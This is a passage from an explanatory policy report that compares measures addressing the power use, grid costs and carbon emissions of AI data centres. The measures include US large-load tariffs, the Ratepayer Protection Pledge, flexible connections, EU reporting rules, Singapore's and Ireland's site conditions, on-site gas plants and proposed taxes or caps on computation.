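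After Ohio adopted its tariff, requests for connections there fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. Much of the drop was probably speculative requests rather than cancelled data centres, because developers often file requests in several places for one project and the tariff made that expensive. Removing speculative requests still helps the climate indirectly, because a utility that plans for 30 GW may build gas plants for customers who never connect.

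Tariffs mostly cover the utility's own lines and plants, so households remain exposed to wholesale prices. PJM will pay power plants about $16.4 billion to be available during the 12 months from June 2028, and an independent monitor attributes about $6.3 billion of that to data centres (Egan, 2026, *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*). PJM serves about 67 million people, so the data centres' share is over $90 per person, although businesses will pay some of it.

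Canary Media's *PJM’s old way of getting power built isn’t working* describes PJM's plan for a special auction in which data centres would pay directly for the new power plants and batteries they need. When PJM's members voted for it in mid-2026, it still needed final approval from PJM and the federal government. Gas plants would qualify along with clean ones.

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation, pay for all the grid upgrades their data centres need, and keep paying even if they don't use the power, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). More than 300 organisations, including governors and utilities, have since joined, according to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection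 Pledge* page.

The pledge is nonbinding, and utilities and regulators will have to put it into effect, as Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* reports. An adviser at the Sierra Club, an environmental group, called it a "pinky promise" in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*. The Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises energy regulators, agrees that the pledge changes no policy directly but thinks it gives negotiators a useful reference point. A state regulator can now ask a company to sign a contract for what it has already promised in public.

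Neither the pledge nor most tariffs require the new power to be clean. A company can keep its promise to households by building a gas plant, whose carbon dioxide emissions are still an externality.

### Faster connections for flexible data centres

Grids need enough plants and lines for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time. Suppose a region has 100 GW of plants and demand that normally peaks at 98 GW. A group of data centres that needs 5 GW at all times would require 3 GW of new plants. If the group agreed to use 3 GW less during the 50 hours of the year when supply is tightest, the region could connect it without building new plants. The data centres would lose about 0.3% of their annual computing.

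The IEA recommends offering such customers faster connections in return for cutting their load. PJM's board proposed a version of this in January 2026 for loads above 50 MW. Loads that bring their own generation would connect quickly, and the others would have to cut back when supply is short, according to Energy Central's *PJM board calls for backstop auction in data center interconnection plan*. In July PJM (2026) said it would soon ask the federal energy regulator to approve its special auction and a proposal called Connect and Manage.

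Operators worry about leaving chips idle and breaking commitments to customers. Many will need large batteries anyway, because the power draw of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, which could also carry them through brief cuts in grid power.

Flexibility could still raise emissions, as MIT Climate Portal's *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid* (2025) warns. Moving a megawatt-hour of computing from a summer evening, when gas plants meet the extra demand, to a night when coal plants do adds about 600 kg of carbon dioxide. Moving it to a windy night with power to spare would instead cut emissions by 400 kg. Data centres that reduce their use of the grid by starting diesel generators would also add to local pollution. Flexible connection saves money almost everywhere, but it reliably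 helps the climate only where the spare power is clean or a carbon price encourages companies to shift work to cleaner hours.

### Reporting and efficiency rules

The EU has some of the broadest reporting rules. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and share of renewable power every year. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's actual or estimated energy use, but they have to provide this information only to regulators, not to the public.

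Germany went further in its 2023 Energy Efficiency Act, which limited the power that data centres opening from July 2026 could use for cooling and other overhead to 20% of what their computers use. A site that cut its overhead from 50% to 20% would save a fifth of its electricity. The best operators already meet the standard, so the rule mainly affects inefficient sites.

While chips are scarce, rules against wasteful cooling reduce electricity use, because the number of chips doesn't change. More efficient software mostly gets more work out of the same chips instead. If a site is short of power rather than chips, the cooling rules save no electricity, because the operator will use the spare power to run more chips.

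Efficiency standards and site-level energy reports don't measure how useful the computing is. A data centre with excellent cooling can generate text that nobody reads, and reports on whole sites don't give the energy used per token or per cache read. Requiring companies to publish those figures wouldn't cut emissions directly, but it would let businesses compare providers and show regulators whether a tax on tokens or on electricity would fall on the right activity.

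### Conditions for new sites in Singapore and Ireland

Unlike the American moratoria, the rules in Singapore and Ireland now allow data centres that meet certain conditions. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and since 2022 has allowed a limited amount of new capacity. Applicants for grid connections must show that they serve the country's strategic objectives, according to BloombergNEF. Other governments have borrowed this selective approach. Spain, for example, ranks applications by sustainability.

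Choosing applicants by merit lets a small country get more value from scarce power. But many of the projects that Singapore turned away went to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia. Singapore generates most of its electricity from gas, while Malaysia uses a lot of coal. If a data centre moves from a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour to one that emits 600, its emissions rise by half.

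Data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and the country requires new ones to provide generating capacity. They must also match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. To meet the renewable requirement, a 100 MW data centre would need about 270 MW of new wind turbines if the turbines produced 30% of their maximum output on average. BloombergNEF expects the rules to encourage gas plants too, because the wind doesn't always blow.

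If gas plants emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and every unit of the new wind power replaces gas power on the grid, the data centre would add about 70,000 tonnes a year, compared with 350,000 if it ran on gas alone. Emissions would be higher if the grid had to waste some of the wind power on stormy nights. Ireland's rule allows yearly matching, so it has the same weakness as the solar contract, but it requires new plants, which most corporate claims don't.

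### Gas plants on a data centre's own site

BloombergNEF estimates that on-site gas plants at American data centres would emit 345 million tonnes a year if companies built all those announced. That is about as much as the IEA expects from all the world's data centres in 2035. The firm puts the increase at 10% of the US power sector's 2025 emissions, presumably because it subtracts the emissions the same data centres would have caused by using the grid. Companies will not build them all, and the IEA's forecast for on-site gas in 2030 implies at most about 95 million tonnes a year.

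These plants need air permits from state or local regulators, which limit pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Since President Trump revoked the endangerment finding, the federal government no longer considers itself obliged to limit their carbon dioxide. States can still act, as New York did when it halted permits for cryptocurrency miners' power plants and for large data centres.

A carbon price alone would not persuade companies to wait for the grid. A 100 MW data centre running at 55% load uses about 480 million kWh a year. At Couch's 75 Wh per dollar, that electricity supports roughly $6.4 billion of AI sales. If gas plants supplied it all, the climate damage at $190 a tonne would be about $37 million. Sales are not the same as profit or benefit, and much computing goes to training instead of customers, but even a tenth of those sales would be worth far more than a carbon charge equal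 to that damage.

The damage over the plant's lifetime is easier to prevent. If the turbines run for 20 years, it would total about $730 million before discounting, mostly from the years after the data centre could have joined the grid. BloombergNEF warns that companies may find it cheaper to keep running plants they had intended as temporary. A regulator could let a plant open quickly on a permit that limits it to emergency use once a grid connection is available. The company would still get its early start but would lose the cheap power it expected later, and it might ask for a higher price or go to a state with looser rules.

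### Taxing or capping computation

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for the computing that companies use to run AI models. Each company would receive allowances, and efficient companies could sell any they didn't need. Bornstein and Bedi want the system to help universities and small companies as well as cut emissions.

The effect depends on how the government hands out allowances. It can give each company a fraction of what the company used in the past. If that fraction is 90%, a company that used 100 units receives 90, total computing falls, and a newcomer receives nothing. The government can instead multiply each company's output by an efficiency benchmark. If the benchmark is 10 units for every thousand tokens, a company that needs only 8 can sell the other 2. But a company that doubles its output also doubles its allowances, so total computing can keep growing.

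Bornstein and Bedi also discuss a tax on the tokens that companies sell. It would discourage some wasteful use, particularly if it led companies to replace flat subscriptions with charges for each use. But the tax would match the environmental damage poorly, because reloading a token from memory may take a small fraction of the energy needed to generate one. Even a perfect count of computation would not distinguish a data centre running on nuclear power from one running on coal. Chips do more computing per kilowatt-hour each year, so a fixed cap on computation would become stricter per unit of pollution over time, even if the power became completely clean.

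No government has adopted such a cap for environmental reasons. US limits on chip exports to China, adopted for other reasons, have had a similar effect, and Bornstein and Bedi credit them with pushing the Chinese company DeepSeek to develop more efficient models. That supports the claim that scarcity encourages efficiency, but it doesn't show that total energy use fell.

The AI taxes now before Congress are mostly meant to share the gains from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to create a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, so such a tax could pass when other AI rules can't. Unlike a carbon tax, a tax on AI has to define AI, which is hard when the same data centre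 handles both searches and chatbots.

### Policies that push the other way

Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. If a company buys $3 billion of computers for a 100 MW site and the state waives a 6% tax, the company saves $180 million, or $36 million a year when the computers are replaced every five years. On the average US grid, at $190 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the same site does about $31 million of climate damage a year. In this example, the exemption saves the company more than a carbon tax covering all of that damage would cost it.

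Slow Boring defends tax exemptions for data centres because a state expects to collect more from a data centre it attracts than it gives up. That can be true for one state. But if every neighbouring state offers the same exemption, they all lose revenue on data centres that companies would have built somewhere nearby anyway. Ohio and Utah have begun to limit their incentives or attach conditions. A state could also limit its exemption to data centres that bring new clean power.

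The federal government has made dirty power easier to supply. The White House lists among its achievements faster energy permits and keeping 17,000 MW of power plants from closing. If those were all coal plants running half the time, they would emit about 75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, more than two-thirds of the total that Muller's figures imply for all the country's data centres, including crypto mines. But some of that power would have gone to other customers, and if the plants had closed, gas plants would have replaced much of their output and emitted perhaps 30 million tonnes.

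Faster permits can speed up a wind farm or a power line as easily as a gas turbine, so they don't always harm the climate. BloombergNEF considers quick grid connections the more sustainable option in the United States and Europe, because the alternative there is often on-site gas power. It warns that in countries where the grid runs mainly on coal, quick connections could increase fossil-fuel use unless clean power expands too.

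### Cleaner, smaller or only fairer

| Policy | Damage per kWh | Amount of AI use | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price on the whole economy | Large cut, over years | Very small cut | Emitters and their customers |
| Flat tax on data centres' electricity | Little change | Very small cut | AI companies and users |
| New clean power, matched by hour and place | Large cut | Almost no change | AI companies |
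| Large-load tariffs and the pledge | Little change, or a rise if companies build gas | Fewer speculative projects | Moves costs from households to companies |
| Flexible connection | Depends on which plants are spare | Slight rise, from faster building | Saves money for most customers |
| EU reporting and efficiency rules | Small cut in cooling waste | Almost no change | Data centre operators |
| Conditions in Singapore and Ireland | Cut at home, possible rise abroad | Moves much of it | Developers |
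| Limits on on-site gas | Large cut at affected sites | Some delay | Developers |
| Cap on computation | No direct change | Could cut it a lot | AI companies and users |
| Tax exemptions | No direct change | Slight rise | Taxpayers |

Most policies that reduce the environmental damage hardly affect how much AI people use. That is an advantage if most use is worth far more than the damage it causes, as the earlier estimates suggest. Only a cap on computation could cut use sharply, and unless companies could trade allowances freely, it would stop cancer research as readily as machine-written advertising.

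The policies that American governments have adopted fastest mostly change who pays. They respond to voters' main complaint, and companies accept them because electricity is a small part of their costs, so companies could also afford a clean-power requirement in the same contracts. A state regulator that already demands 12 years of payments could also demand that the new supply be clean, nearby and available when the data centre runs. Companies would object mainly to the delay, because clean plants also face waits for equipment and grid connections. A regulator could allow gas for the first few years and set a date for replacing it.
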